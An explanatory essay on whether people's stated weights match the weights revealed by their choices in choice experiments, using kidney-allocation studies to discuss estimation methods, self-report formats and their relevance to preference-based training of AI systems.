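# Stated and revealed preferences in choice experiments: do people's accounts of how they decided match their choices?

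## What people say mattered and what their choices imply

A choice experiment is a way of finding out how people weigh one consideration against another. Researchers describe a set of options by the same short list of properties, vary those properties from question to question, and record which option each participant picks. Market researchers use the method to study what buyers want from a house or a car. Others have taken it to moral problems, among them the question of who should get a kidney when two patients need one and only one is available. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, put this pair of hypothetical patients, among many others, to the participants in their survey:

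| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Child dependents | 0 | 3 |
| Life years gained from the transplant | 10 | 10 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 5 |
| Expected weekly working hours after the transplant | 20 | 20 |
| Alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis | 0 | 1 |
| Past violent crimes | 0 | 2 |
| Obesity level | Obese | Normal weight |
| Chance of rejecting the kidney | 5% | 5% |

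A question with two options and one choice is a pairwise comparison. The patients match on four lines. On the other four, A drank less and has no convictions, while B has three children and is not obese. If a participant gives the kidney to B, what mattered to this person?

Keswani and colleagues used two methods to find out what mattered to participants, and the results were slightly different. They inferred each person's priorities from the pattern of their choices. Each session had 60 comparisons, and some people completed five sessions. After the fifth session, they also asked participants to describe their strategy in words, score how much each property had influenced them, and rank all eight properties from most to least influential.

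### Weights and rules

Each line of the table is an attribute, a property on which the options can differ. (Some papers write "feature" or "cue".) An attribute's weight is how much it influences the choice. A decision rule is the way a person gets from the attributes to a choice, and a weight means little without the rule it belongs to. Suppose one participant gives a patient one point for each child, takes one away for each crime, and ignores the rest. B scores three minus two and A scores zero, so B gets the kidney. A second participant looks only at the number of children and also chooses B. If B had one child instead of three, the first participant would score B at minus one and switch to A, but the second would still choose B.

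A single choice reveals very little about how a person weighs different attributes, and some choices reveal nothing. In Keswani and colleagues' sample question, patient A has waited longer than patient B (nine years versus three), would gain more years of life (25 versus 15), is less likely to reject the kidney (1% versus 10%), and does at least as well on every other attribute. Almost anyone would pick A, whatever weights they use. A choice gives information about weights only when each option is better on some attribute, and it takes many such choices to tell one set of priorities from another.

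A revealed weight is the influence an attribute had on a person's choices according to a statistical model fitted to those choices. One standard model, which goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, assumes that the person adds things up:

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{choose } A)}{P(\text{choose } B)} = \sum_F \beta_F \,(A_F - B_F)$$

Here $A_F$ and $B_F$ are the two patients' values on attribute $F$, and $\beta_F$ is the revealed weight on it. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of choosing A. In the pair above, four differences are zero, so according to the model the choice depends only on the weights for children, drinks, crimes and obesity.

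A stated weight is how much a person says an attribute influenced their choices. It is one part of the person's account, which is everything they report about how they decided, including scores, rankings, free text and the name of a strategy.

The word "revealed" overstates what the method can show. In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, the psychologist Paul Hoffman (1960) argued that an equation that perfectly predicts someone's judgments does not necessarily identify the mental process behind them, because different equations can make identical predictions. For example, a judge who adds two positive numbers X and Y gives the same answers as one who takes the square root of X² + Y² + 2XY. Hoffman compared this to calcite and aragonite, which have the same chemical formula but different crystal structures, so a chemist's description can be correct and still leave out what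 separates them. Similarly, a fitted weight can summarise choices very well without describing how the person made them, so a mismatch with the person's own account does not by itself prove the account wrong.

### Two meanings of "stated" and "revealed"

Economists use "stated" and "revealed" preferences differently, which causes much confusion. In the theory that Paul Samuelson began in 1938, consumers reveal a preference for one bundle of goods when they buy it although they could have afforded another. Stated preferences are people's answers to hypothetical questions, such as what they would pay to protect a forest. By that usage, every choice in the kidney study is a stated preference, because the patients were invented and nobody received an organ.

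Research on whether people know their own weights takes both kinds of evidence from the same experiment. Researchers infer the revealed weights from a person's hypothetical choices and take the stated weights from what that person says about those choices. The gap between them therefore differs from the more familiar gap between what people tell a pollster and what they do with their money. Someone who would decide quite differently in a real hospital could still accurately describe how he or she answered the survey. In the older literature, Hoffman called the two kinds of weights "subjective" and "relative", and later authors compared "stated" with "captured" policies.

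### Policy capturing

That last phrase comes from psychologists who studied expert judgment. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, trace the approach to Hammond's 1955 paper. One of Hammond's students had asked ten clinicians to judge the intelligence of 78 patients from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. Hammond fitted a regression equation to each clinician's judgments of half the patients and used it to predict that clinician's judgments of the rest. The median correlation between prediction and judgment was 0.85, so a simple weighted sum could approximate a trained clinician's judgments, though not necessarily the reasoning behind them.

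Hammond first wanted to know why clinicians were accurate or inaccurate, which requires a correct answer to compare their judgments with. Often no such answer exists, or researchers can't obtain it. Much of the later work therefore dropped the question of accuracy and described only how each judge weighted the information. This became known as policy capturing, or judgment analysis. Once a researcher has an equation for a judge's policy, the obvious next step is to ask the judge for one too. Hoffman had judges divide 100 points among the items of information according to their importance, and compared the points with the regression weights. Two of these judges had rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine items of information about each person. The regression predicted one judge's ratings almost without error, but the less predictable judge's points were closer to the fitted weights.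 How well a model fits a person is evidently separate from how well that person can describe their policy.

In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) asked a stockbroker to name the fewest factors on which he could comfortably base a recommendation. The broker chose eleven, including dividend yield, near-term prospects and the trend in sales volume. Slovic combined high and low values of these factors to create 128 imaginary companies. The broker and a colleague rated every company on a nine-point scale from "strongly recommend not buying" to "strongly recommend buying", which took each of them at least nine hours over three weeks. They then divided 100 points among the factors according to their importance. Slovic used analysis of variance, a method related to regression, which could also detect when a broker interpreted one factor differently depending on another. For example, the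 first broker viewed a falling price as worse when sales volume was high, because it meant that everyone was selling.

By 1971 there was enough of this research for Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein to write a review that took up the body of a journal issue. The review drew attention to serious discrepancies between what judges reported and what the statistics showed. Edwards (1971), introducing it in *Bayesian and Regression Models of Human Information Processing*, called it "magnificent". But he and John later wrote in *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions* (John and Edwards, 1978) that its conclusions were no longer justifiable, "if they ever were".

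That disagreement was partly about the purpose of the comparison. Dhami and Mumpower note that many psychologists used it to test the judge's "insight", treating the fitted weights as correct. John and Edwards came from decision analysis, which aims to help people choose well. They treated questioning people and fitting their choices as two ways of measuring the same quantity, so an error in either method could cause a discrepancy. People are inconsistent when they have to consider many attributes at once, which adds noise to the weights estimated from their choices.

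### Why developers of AI systems have a stake in this

A wrong account of one's own preferences can do damage. *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) describes a car buyer who tells the salesman that off-road driving matters most to him, when fuel economy actually does, and who ends up paying $100 a week to fill the tank of a Jeep. The salesman made the mistake of relying on what the customer said, whereas preference-based training of AI systems relies on what people choose.

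In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses from an AI system and pick the better one. Developers then fit a second model, called a reward model, that gives higher scores to the kind of response people picked, and train the system to produce responses that score well. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and adjusts the system directly from the comparisons. In both cases, developers fit a model to people's choices and treat the result as what people value, which is also the logic of the kidney equation. Keswani and colleagues adapted direct preference optimisation to their patients as one of the methods they tested.

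Keswani and colleagues also found that some participants came to rely on fewer attributes from one session to the next. These participants may have grown tired and begun to skim, or they may have thought it over and decided that most of the attributes didn't matter. An AI system meant to follow their values should ignore the change if it came from fatigue and adopt it if it came from reflection, but the choices look the same in both cases. Keswani and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of learning from choices and ask for data on people's reasons. Their argument is sound, but such data are useful only if people can report their reasons with some accuracy, which the policy-capturing researchers debated.

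### Three questions about one choice

"What people value" can mean at least three things: what influenced their choice, what they believe influenced it, and what they think should influence it.

If a participant regularly passes over patients who used to drink, his revealed weight on alcohol is large. He may sincerely say that drinking played no part in his choices, in which case he is probably wrong about what influenced him. He may say that it did play a part and that he regrets it, because he regards alcoholism as an illness and does not think sick people should lose their place for it. In that case he knows what influenced him but rejects it. Or he may have knowingly counted the drinking and stand by that. A system that learns only from his choices will give former drinkers lower priority in all three cases.

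Researchers who compare stated with revealed weights are trying to answer the first two questions, and they have to word their instructions carefully so that participants don't answer the one about what should matter instead. Cash and Oppenheimer had people choose among imaginary homes and then told them to recall the weights they had used, not to judge afresh how important each attribute was. They call this distinction critical. Even so, one of their two response formats was a scale from "not at all important" to "extremely important", and a participant could easily use it to report what they cared about rather than what had influenced their choices. The kidney study's ranking question is more precise because it is about how much influence each attribute "had on your decisions". None of that study's four closing questions was about which attributes ought to count.

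Participants who are asked what influenced their choices may instead say what should have influenced them. If the participant who regrets his treatment of drinkers does this, he will put alcohol at the bottom of his list. The analyst will then find a large revealed weight beside a small stated one and conclude that he doesn't know what influenced him. An analyst can also make the opposite error and treat an accurate account as an endorsement. A person can report a prejudice that matches his choices exactly and still not want anyone to build it into an AI system. Keswani and colleagues suggest aligning AI with the "ideal" preference that a user thinks is right, which means finding out what the user thinks should matter. Even a perfect match between stated and revealed weights would not show that.

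## Estimating weights from choices

No statistical model can rescue a badly designed set of questions, so the estimation of weights begins before anyone has made a choice.

### Designing the questions

Suppose that in a survey, every patient with children would gain 20 years of life from the kidney and every childless patient would gain 10. A participant who always picks the parents may care about children, years, or both, and we can't tell which from the choices. Researchers therefore vary the attributes independently, so that a patient's number of children is unrelated to the other attributes in the table.

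Varying every attribute independently produces some absurd options. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, had people choose among imaginary high schools. A random draw could have created a school where only 20% of students pass the state tests but the average score on the ACT, a college admission test, is an excellent 27. Cash and Oppenheimer banned that combination and a few others, which made the options more believable but the effects of the attributes a little harder to separate.

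Random draws also waste questions. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) analysed kidney choices in which each patient had four attributes with three possible levels each. If two such patients are drawn at random, there is a 38% chance that one is at least as good as the other on every attribute, which leaves nothing to trade off. With eight three-level attributes the chance is only 8%, but participants have twice as much to read. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) avoided ties by making the two homes in each question differ substantially on all nine attributes.

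Researchers can't ask about every possible pair of options. Veldwijk, Lambooij and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Including an Opt-Out Option in Discrete Choice Experiments*, described lifestyle programmes for people with diabetes by five attributes with three levels each, which gives 243 possible programmes and 29,403 pairs. They used software to pick 18 pairs in which the levels appeared about equally often and the two programmes rarely had the same level of an attribute. They gave each patient nine of these pairs.

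The number of choices each participant needs to make depends on whether the researcher wants to estimate the weights of a group or of one person. Most marketing studies ask each participant for 15 choices or fewer, and Cash and Oppenheimer asked for 14, each among three schools. Morris and colleagues wanted to estimate each person's weights and decision rule. They simulated participants whose weights and rules they knew, found that recovering these took a large number of choices, and settled on 100. They also made people wait seven seconds before each answer, to discourage clicking through. One of the two kidney studies collected still more, about 383 usable answers per person over ten days.

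Participants may tire and start to skim in longer surveys. Researchers can instead get more information from each question by asking for a ranking, as Robinson, Ahrenshop and Kosmidis (2026) propose. Someone who ranks four options has in effect answered six pairwise comparisons.

### Allowing "equal" and "depends"

Most choice experiments force participants to pick one of the options. The usual argument is that people who can decline will avoid the hard trade-offs the researcher wants to see. But a forced answer looks the same whether the participant had a strong preference or none.

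In January 2026, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, showed how much this can matter when the participants are language models. They asked 24 models which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, should take priority, and went through all the pairs that 16 values can form. This gave a stated ranking. For the revealed ranking they used 3,000 dilemmas, each with two possible actions, and counted a win for the values behind the action that the model chose. They then correlated the two rankings under three sets of instructions:

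| Abstract questions about values | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varies widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| "Equal" and "depends" allowed | Forced choice | Much higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| "Equal" and "depends" allowed | "Equal" and "depends" allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The explanation is that the researchers discarded neutral answers. Depending on the model, 48% to 100% of answers to the abstract questions were neutral. Without them, the stated ranking uses only comparisons where the model clearly favoured one side, and those agree better with its behaviour. In the dilemmas, many models gave so many neutral answers that too few decisions remained to rank 16 values. So a correlation of 0.2 or 0.7 depends on the questionnaire as well as the model. It also doesn't measure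 the kind of self-knowledge that matters for choice experiments, because the models stated general priorities and did not report what had influenced their earlier choices.

For humans, the closest evidence again comes from kidney allocation. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked two groups to choose between patients in 15 pairs and let one group answer "flip a coin". That group chose the coin in 275 of its 930 answers. If people flip only when they have no preference, splitting the coin flips evenly between the patients should reproduce the votes of the group that had no coin. This split gives the more popular patient in each pair 77% of the votes, but the group without the coin gave that patient 83%. Leaving the flips out gives 89%. Assuming the groups were otherwise alike, people who would have flipped a coin choose the more popular patient about 71% of the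 time when they have to choose, so they do lean one way but would rather not act on it.

McElfresh and colleagues report how participants allocate a kidney between two patients who differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other four. Participants overwhelmingly give it to the lighter drinker when forced to choose, but most prefer to flip a coin when that is an option. Researchers who offer only the forced choice can't tell that a person thinks the preference too slight to decide who gets a kidney.

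The weights seem to be less sensitive than the votes to the extra option. In a second experiment with 40 pairs per person, McElfresh and colleagues found that participants favoured younger patients, lighter drinkers and those with more dependents, with similar weights whether or not the coin was offered. Studies of health programmes mostly agree, although their extra option is usually "neither", which means refusing both programmes rather than calling them equal. Veldwijk and colleagues had the same patients answer with and without this option. About a fifth of them refused every programme, yet the attributes kept the same order of importance, and only the money value of one attribute, the exercise schedule, changed significantly. *Blood Donors' Preferences Toward Incentives for Donation in China* reports no significant differences. These results are reassuring, but Miller and Ziegler (2024),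 in *Preferential abstention in conjoint experiments*, show theoretically that an option to abstain can change the size of an attribute's estimated effect and even its sign.

None of these studies recorded people's stated weights, so none can show whether neutral answers bring human accounts closer to human choices. More relevant evidence comes from a dispute about the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Their choices favoured some groups over others, including women over men. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that the format gave people no way to ask for equal treatment. In their own survey, 87.7% of those who had to choose between men and women saved the women, but 97.9% of another group, who could also choose to treat both equally, did so.

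Awad and colleagues, who ran the Moral Machine, replied that the word "kill" appeared in the two unequal options and not in the equal one. They also had unpublished data from 585,531 users who, after making their choices, had set a slider for each of nine attributes, with equal treatment at the midpoint. The sliders broadly matched the choices on eight of the nine. On social status, users favoured people of high status in their choices but equality on the slider.

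That agreement is impressive, but two features of the sliders make it weaker evidence of self-knowledge. Each slider started at a position the website had estimated from the user's choices, so a user who barely moved it would appear to have excellent self-knowledge. The website also asked how important each attribute *should* be, so the gap on social status may mean that users disapproved of their choices, not that they misunderstood them.

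### From choices to weights

The Bradley–Terry equation gives the log-odds of a choice. Solved for the probability, it becomes the logistic formula:

$$P(\text{choose } A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}, \qquad d = \sum_F \beta_F\,(A_F - B_F)$$

Suppose a participant's weights are 0.5 per dependent and 0.08 per year of life gained. Patient A has 2 dependents and would gain 10 years, and patient B has none and would gain 20. The dependents contribute 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 in favour of A, and the years contribute 0.08 × (10 − 20) = −0.8. The log-odds of choosing A are therefore 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2, a 55% chance. The ratio of the two weights, 0.5 / 0.08, means that this participant values one dependent as much as 6.25 years of life gained.

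In practice, the analyst knows the participant's choices and has to estimate the weights. Any set of weights gives a probability for each choice. With the weights above, the probability for this question is 0.55 if the participant chose A and 0.45 if he chose B. The computer multiplies these probabilities across all the questions and searches for the weights that make the product largest, a method called maximum likelihood.

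The size of the weights reflects consistency as well as importance. If we double both weights, a dependent is still worth 6.25 years, but the log-odds become 0.4 and the chance of choosing A rises to 60%. The participant has the same priorities but follows them more consistently. A larger raw weight on dependents therefore doesn't necessarily mean that one person cares more about them than another does. To address this, Morris and colleagues confine the weights to a scale from −1 to 1 and estimate consistency separately.

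Careless answers have the opposite effect. Suppose someone would choose A nine times out of ten when paying attention, but clicks at random on every fifth question. That person will choose A 82% of the time, and the log-odds of choosing A fall from 2.2 to 1.5. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, who repeated eight prominent choice experiments, argue that measurement error in such surveys is often substantial and biases the results. Averaging over more participants doesn't remove this bias, because everyone's careless clicks shift the estimates in the same direction.

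Perfect consistency also makes weights hard to estimate. If a participant always picks the patient with more dependents, a larger weight on dependents always fits the choices better than a smaller one, so the estimate grows without limit. The analyst has to add an assumption that limits the size of the weights.

### Importance depends on the range

A weight of 0.5 per dependent cannot be directly compared with a weight of 0.08 per year, because the units differ. If the survey counted decades instead of years, the second weight would be 0.8, but the participant's preferences would be the same.

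The standard solution is to multiply each weight by the range of its attribute in the survey, which gives the largest difference that the attribute can make, and then to express the results as shares of their total. Here is our participant in three surveys that differ only in how many dependents a patient can have:

| Dependents in the survey | Life-years in the survey | Largest effect of dependents | Largest effect of life-years | Share for dependents | Share for life-years |
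|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0 to 20 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 56% | 44% |
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 20 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 38% | 62% |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 20 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 24% | 76% |

The participant's values are the same in every row, but if he says that dependents mattered most to him, the analyst will call him right in the first survey and wrong in the other two. A revealed weight of this kind therefore depends on the set of questions, and a participant can match it only if he has those questions in mind when he reports his own weight. If he is thinking of real transplant patients, who may differ from one another much more or much less than the invented ones do, he can describe his priorities accurately and still disagree with the analyst.

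### Part-worths

With a single weight per attribute, every step must count the same, so a second dependent adds as much as the first. An analyst can instead estimate a separate value for each level, called a part-worth. If a participant's part-worths for 0, 1 and 2 dependents were 0, 0.9 and 1.0, having any dependents would matter a great deal to that participant, but the number of dependents would hardly matter.

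Cash and Oppenheimer calculated their revealed weights from part-worths. If $U_j$ is the list of a person's part-worths for attribute $j$, then

$$\text{revealed weight}_j = 100 \times \frac{\max U_j - \min U_j}{\sum_i (\max U_i - \min U_i)}$$

Replacing the straight lines in the table above with part-worths can change the ranking of the attributes. For example, a parent might want a school with a mixed student body and dislike both a very low and a very high percentage of minority students. A single weight can only represent a preference that steadily rises or falls with the percentage, so the best-fitting weight would be close to zero. The part-worths would peak in the middle and have a large range, so the attribute could rank last with a single weight and first with part-worths.

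The formula drops the direction of the preference, so a parent who seeks out minority students and one who avoids them can receive the same revealed weight. It also gives a positive share to an attribute that a person ignores completely, because a range is never negative and chance will make some of the attribute's estimated part-worths a little higher than others. A participant who correctly reports a weight of zero will then seem to have understated the attribute's importance.

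### Hierarchical Bayes estimation

Seven attributes with five levels each require 35 part-worths, but each participant in Cash and Oppenheimer's study made only 14 choices. No method could estimate that many numbers from one person's answers alone, so they used hierarchical Bayes estimation, which also draws on everyone else's answers. It treats each person's part-worths as a draw from a distribution that describes the whole group, and estimates the group distribution and the individual part-worths together. Their software adjusted the estimates over 20,000 rounds, discarded the first half, and averaged the rest.

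The result for each person is a compromise between that person's own choices and the group. In the simplest case, with one weight and bell-shaped uncertainty, the compromise is an average in which each side counts in proportion to its precision (one divided by the variance). Suppose a participant's choices suggest a weight of 0.9 with a standard error of 0.4, while weights in the group average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The precisions are 6.25 and 25, so the estimate is

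$$\frac{6.25 \times 0.9 + 25 \times 0.3}{6.25 + 25} = 0.42$$

If more questions brought the standard error down to 0.1, the estimate would be 0.78.

For most purposes this is an improvement, because an extreme result from 14 choices is usually a fluke. It also keeps the estimate finite for the participant whose weight would otherwise grow without limit. But it is less accurate for people who really are unusual. If this participant's true weight is 0.9 and he reports it correctly, a short survey will make him seem to have exaggerated it by a factor of two. Such estimates depend partly on what other people want, which limits their use for judging self-knowledge.

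### SHAP values

A neural network or a large collection of decision trees can predict choices without containing any single number that represents the weight of "dependents". For such models, analysts often use SHAP values, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. They adapted the game theorist Lloyd Shapley's method for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

The SHAP calculation starts from the model's average prediction, adds the attributes of a particular case one at a time, and records how much each one changes the prediction. Because the change can depend on which attributes have already been added, the calculation is repeated for every possible order and the results are averaged. In a logistic model with independent attributes, the order makes no difference, and each SHAP value is the attribute's weight times the difference between the patients on that attribute.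 For the pair above, the SHAP values are 1.0 for dependents and −0.8 for life-years, which add up to the log-odds of 0.2. To get one number per attribute, the analyst usually averages the absolute SHAP values over all the questions.

If all levels are evenly spaced and equally common, this average gives the same shares as the range method. Suppose patients have 0, 2 or 4 dependents and gain 0, 10 or 20 years. Our participant's average SHAP values are then 0.89 and 0.71, which again give shares of 56% and 44%. Now suppose nine patients in ten have no dependents and the tenth has four. The range is still 0 to 4, so the range method still ranks dependents first. But in most pairs neither patient has any dependents, so the average SHAP value for dependents drops to 0.36, half the figure for life-years.

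Both rankings are correct, but they measure different things. The range method measures how much an attribute could sway this person within the survey, while the average SHAP value measures how much it swayed the predictions for the questions asked. A participant asked what influenced his decisions has more reason to give the second ranking, though he could plausibly give the first.

SHAP values are harder to interpret when attributes interact. If life-years count only for patients without dependents in a fitted model, SHAP splits the joint effect between the two attributes. A participant might describe the same pattern as using life-years "to break ties", which has no obvious equivalent as a percentage. SHAP values also describe the model rather than the person, so they will be misleading about the person if the model is wrong about him.

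### When people don't add things up

All of these methods can produce weights even for someone who did not weigh the attributes. Morris and colleagues list three common ways to simplify a choice between two options. A person can consider only one attribute, use several attributes but give them equal weight, or ignore the size of the differences and note only which option is better on each attribute. A person who combines the last two is counting each option's advantages, a rule psychologists call tallying.

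These heuristics can lead to different choices between the same two patients. Suppose patient A has 2 dependents, 10 life-years to gain and 3 years on the waiting list, while patient B has no dependents, 20 life-years to gain and 4 years on the waiting list. Suppose also that the survey's ranges are 0 to 2 dependents, 10 to 30 life-years and 0 to 10 years of waiting.

| Decision rule | Score for A | Score for B | Choice |
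|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted adding (0.5 per dependent, 0.08 per life-year, 0.05 per year waiting) | 1.95 | 1.80 | A, 54% of the time |
| Single attribute: life-years | 10 | 20 | B |
| Equal weights, each attribute rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 1.3 | 0.9 | A |
| Counting advantages | 1 | 2 | B |

The logistic model can represent a single-attribute rule as a large weight on one attribute and zeros elsewhere, but it can't always reproduce the choices of someone who counts advantages. Imagine three patients: P has 2 dependents, would gain 20 years and has just joined the waiting list; Q has 1 dependent, would gain 10 years and has waited 4 years; R has no dependents, would gain 30 years and has waited 2 years. Someone who counts advantages prefers P to Q, Q to R, and R to P, by two to one each time. No set of weights can reproduce all three preferences, because weights give each patient a total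 score, and if P scores higher than Q and Q scores higher than R, then P must score higher than R. The logistic model will still return three weights and predict many of this person's choices correctly, and its output may not show that the person was using a different rule.

Morris and colleagues therefore fit the heuristics as separate models. For the single-attribute rule, they set one weight to 1 or −1 and the others to 0. For equal weights, they allow only weights of −1, 0 and 1. For the third shortcut, they replace each attribute's actual values with 1 for the better option and 0 for the worse. The heuristics can be combined, except for equal weights with a single attribute, which leaves six models, including ordinary weighted adding.

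They then calculate how probable each model makes the person's choices, averaged over all the weights that the model allows. This averaging keeps weighted adding from always scoring highest, even though it can imitate most single-attribute choosers. A flexible model spreads its probability over many patterns of choice, so a rigid model that happens to be right gives a higher probability to the pattern that occurred. When the researchers tested the procedure on simulated participants, it identified the correct heuristics for more than 80% of them and recovered the weights almost perfectly. Among real participants, weighted adding was the best description of only 40%.

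The choices often don't settle which of the six models is right, and in those cases Morris and colleagues average the weights across models according to each model's probability. This is sensible, but the averages need careful interpretation. If there is a 70% chance that someone looked only at a home's size and a 30% chance that he gave size and kitchen quality equal weight, the kitchen's average weight is 0.3. He can't have used that weight under either model, because it measures the analyst's uncertainty about how he chose.

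### Learning the rule for each attribute

Cousins and colleagues take a more flexible approach, which grew out of what people say about kidney decisions. In interviews, some participants had described treating dependents as a yes-or-no matter, and others had described counting the factors in each patient's favour. The researchers model a choice in two steps. First the person transforms each attribute by an "editing rule", and then a fixed rule combines the results:

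$$P(\text{choose } A) = \sigma\!\left(\sum_F \big[h_F(A_F) - h_F(B_F)\big]\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function from before, and $h_F$ is the editing rule for attribute $F$, which the computer learns from the person's choices. If every $h_F$ is a straight line, this is the ordinary logistic model. But $h_F$ can also be a step (any dependents or none), a curve that flattens out (the first ten years of life count for more than the next ten), or a flat line for an attribute the person ignores. The researchers require only that each rule never changes direction, so more of something can't be good up to a point and bad beyond it. They also allow one attribute to alter the editing rules for the others.

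They fitted the model to each person separately, using 70% of the choices, and tested it on the remaining 30%. They did the same for five simulated decision-makers that they had programmed with heuristics from the interviews. The average percentage of choices predicted correctly was:

| Model | 15 people, four attributes | 40 people, five attributes | Five simulated decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
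| Editing rules, then adding | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

(A model that they label Bradley–Terry did worse on the second group, with 78%, but it scores patients with a neural network instead of a weighted sum.)

On real people's choices, the editing rules are barely more accurate than plain logistic regression. But accuracy doesn't separate the models well here, because 38% of random pairs in the four-attribute study involve no trade-off, and nearly any model that treats fewer crimes as better than more will predict those. If the models got all of them right, they were right on about 84% of the remaining pairs, which are the only ones that can distinguish one set of priorities from another. Two models can easily tie on such a test while describing quite different ways of deciding, as Hoffman warned in 1960.

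The better evidence for the approach comes from the simulated decision-makers, because their true rules are known. One gave a point for having any dependents, a point for more than six years on the waiting list and a point for the larger gain in life-years, with some random noise. The learned editing rules showed a jump between zero and one dependent and another after six years of waiting. The logistic model could only fit a straight line to each.

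The new model beat its rivals for every simulated decision-maker except one, which only counted advantages. The model's formula probably explains this exception. When someone counts advantages, the step from 0 to 2 dependents is worth exactly as much as either the step from 0 to 1 or the step from 1 to 2. But an editing rule gives each patient a value that doesn't depend on the other patient, so the two small steps have to add up to the large one. The model can therefore represent people who simplify an attribute, but not people who only consider which patient is ahead.

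For real participants nobody knows the true rule, and Cousins and colleagues say that their interpretations still need testing with users. In the model they learned for one participant, dependents and drinking had the largest effects on choices, past crimes had almost none, and life-years mattered only when a patient had no dependents. This model predicted 78% of the choices and the logistic model 76%. The difference is well within the variation between test runs, so the choices alone give little reason to prefer it to the logistic model. If the learned model is right, however, this participant has no single weight on life-years for an analyst to find or for the participant to report. A scale from 0 to 100 wouldn't let the participant explain that the importance of life-years depends on whether the patient has dependents.

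## Asking people how they decided

Most researchers still ask people for one number per attribute, because numbers are easy to compare with fitted weights. Others ask people to rank the attributes, tick a few of them or describe how they decided.

Suppose a participant decided mainly by life-years, gave dependents about half as much weight, used waiting time only when two patients were otherwise close, and paid no attention to past drinking. If she knows all this and answers honestly, her answers might look like this:

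| Format | Her answer | Does it force trade-offs? | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed influence score (−3 to +3) | Life-years +3, dependents +2, waiting +1, drinking 0 | No | Exact proportions |
| Importance rating (0 to 100) | 90, 70, 40, 0 | No | Direction |
| Dividing 100 points | 60, 30, 10, 0 | Yes | Direction |
| Ranking | Life-years, dependents, waiting, drinking | Yes | Distances, and whether the last attribute mattered at all |
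| Ticking the attributes used | All but drinking | No | Differences among the ticked attributes |
| Naming the most important attribute | Life-years | Yes | Everything else |
| Free text | "Life-years, then dependents, and waiting time if it was close" | No | Numbers, and whether she ignored drinking or just didn't mention it |
| Choosing among described strategies | "I weighed several attributes" | Only between strategies | Which attributes, and how much |

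Only the free text shows that waiting time was a tie-breaker.

Ratings are quick and work with any number of attributes, but participants can rate everything as important, and many do. In the thesis *Beyond Introspection*, Bilovich (2018) describes a common remedy. Participants first pick the most and least important attributes, which get 100 and 0, and then place the others in between. This spreads the ratings out, but the least important attribute gets 0 even if it mattered a good deal.

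Asking participants to divide 100 points among the attributes forces trade-offs, because a point given to one attribute can't go to another. The task becomes difficult with ten or more attributes. Ranking is easier, but a participant who would divide the points 97, 2 and 1 gives the same ranking as one who would divide them 35, 33 and 32.

People also take cues from the answer scale. Bilovich cites an experiment by Schwarz and colleagues in which participants reported watching more television when the lowest answer was "up to 2½ hours" than when it was "up to half an hour". In Bilovich's own study of milk, eggs and tinned tuna, the rating and points formats did not consistently show the same attribute as most important, although the participants bought these products often.

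A question's format can also presuppose a decision rule. Someone who looked at one attribute has no graded weights to report, and someone who counted advantages can only list the attributes they counted. Morris and colleagues therefore asked everyone to report weights on a 100-point scale, by ticking boxes, and by naming the single attribute they had used most. For each heuristic, they also described a "Strategy A" that used it and a "Strategy B" that did not, checked that participants understood the difference, and asked them to mark a point between the two. Asking all these questions takes longer than using a single rating scale, but the researcher doesn't have to guess the rule in advance.

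### Ranking first, then comparing

Marketers call it self-explication when buyers state their own weights. Netzer and Srinivasan (2011), in *Adaptive Self-Explication of Multiattribute Preferences*, developed a version that forces trade-offs without making anyone divide points among a dozen attributes at once. Participants first rate the levels of each attribute, such as the possible battery lives of a camera, and then rank the attributes. After that they see two attributes at a time and divide 100 points between them. A split of 75 to 25 means that one weight is three times the other, so each answer gives a ratio $r_{ij}$ with

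$$\log W_i - \log W_j = \log r_{ij}$$

A regression on these logarithms estimates the weights $W$.

Twelve attributes can form 66 pairs, but the computer asks about only the most informative ones. It starts with the attributes ranked first, middle and last. For one participant these were resolution, battery life and video clips, with estimated weights of 21.4, 8.5 and 0.7. Four attributes ranked between resolution and battery life, and five between battery life and video clips. The computer multiplies the difference in weight across each interval by the number of attributes inside it, which gives about 52 for the upper interval and 39 for the lower. The upper interval leaves more room for error, so the computer next asks about price, which ranks near the middle of that interval. It estimates the weights of any attributes it never asks about from their places in the ranking.

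Netzer and Srinivasan tested the method on participants' choices among four cameras. It predicted the favourite 61% of the time, compared with 45% for ordinary ratings and 25% for guessing. With the ranking and only one paired comparison, it predicted 52%, so about half of the improvement came from the ranking. In a second study, with laptops, the method predicted 54% of favourites, compared with 46% for adaptive conjoint analysis, a commercial method that combines ratings with comparisons of partly described products.

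These groups were small and mostly students, but the improvement is large, and it came from better questions. Weights from ratings varied only about half as much across attributes as weights from the new method. Netzer and Srinivasan tried stretching the ratings apart mathematically, but the predictions didn't improve, because no calculation could recover information the ratings hadn't captured.

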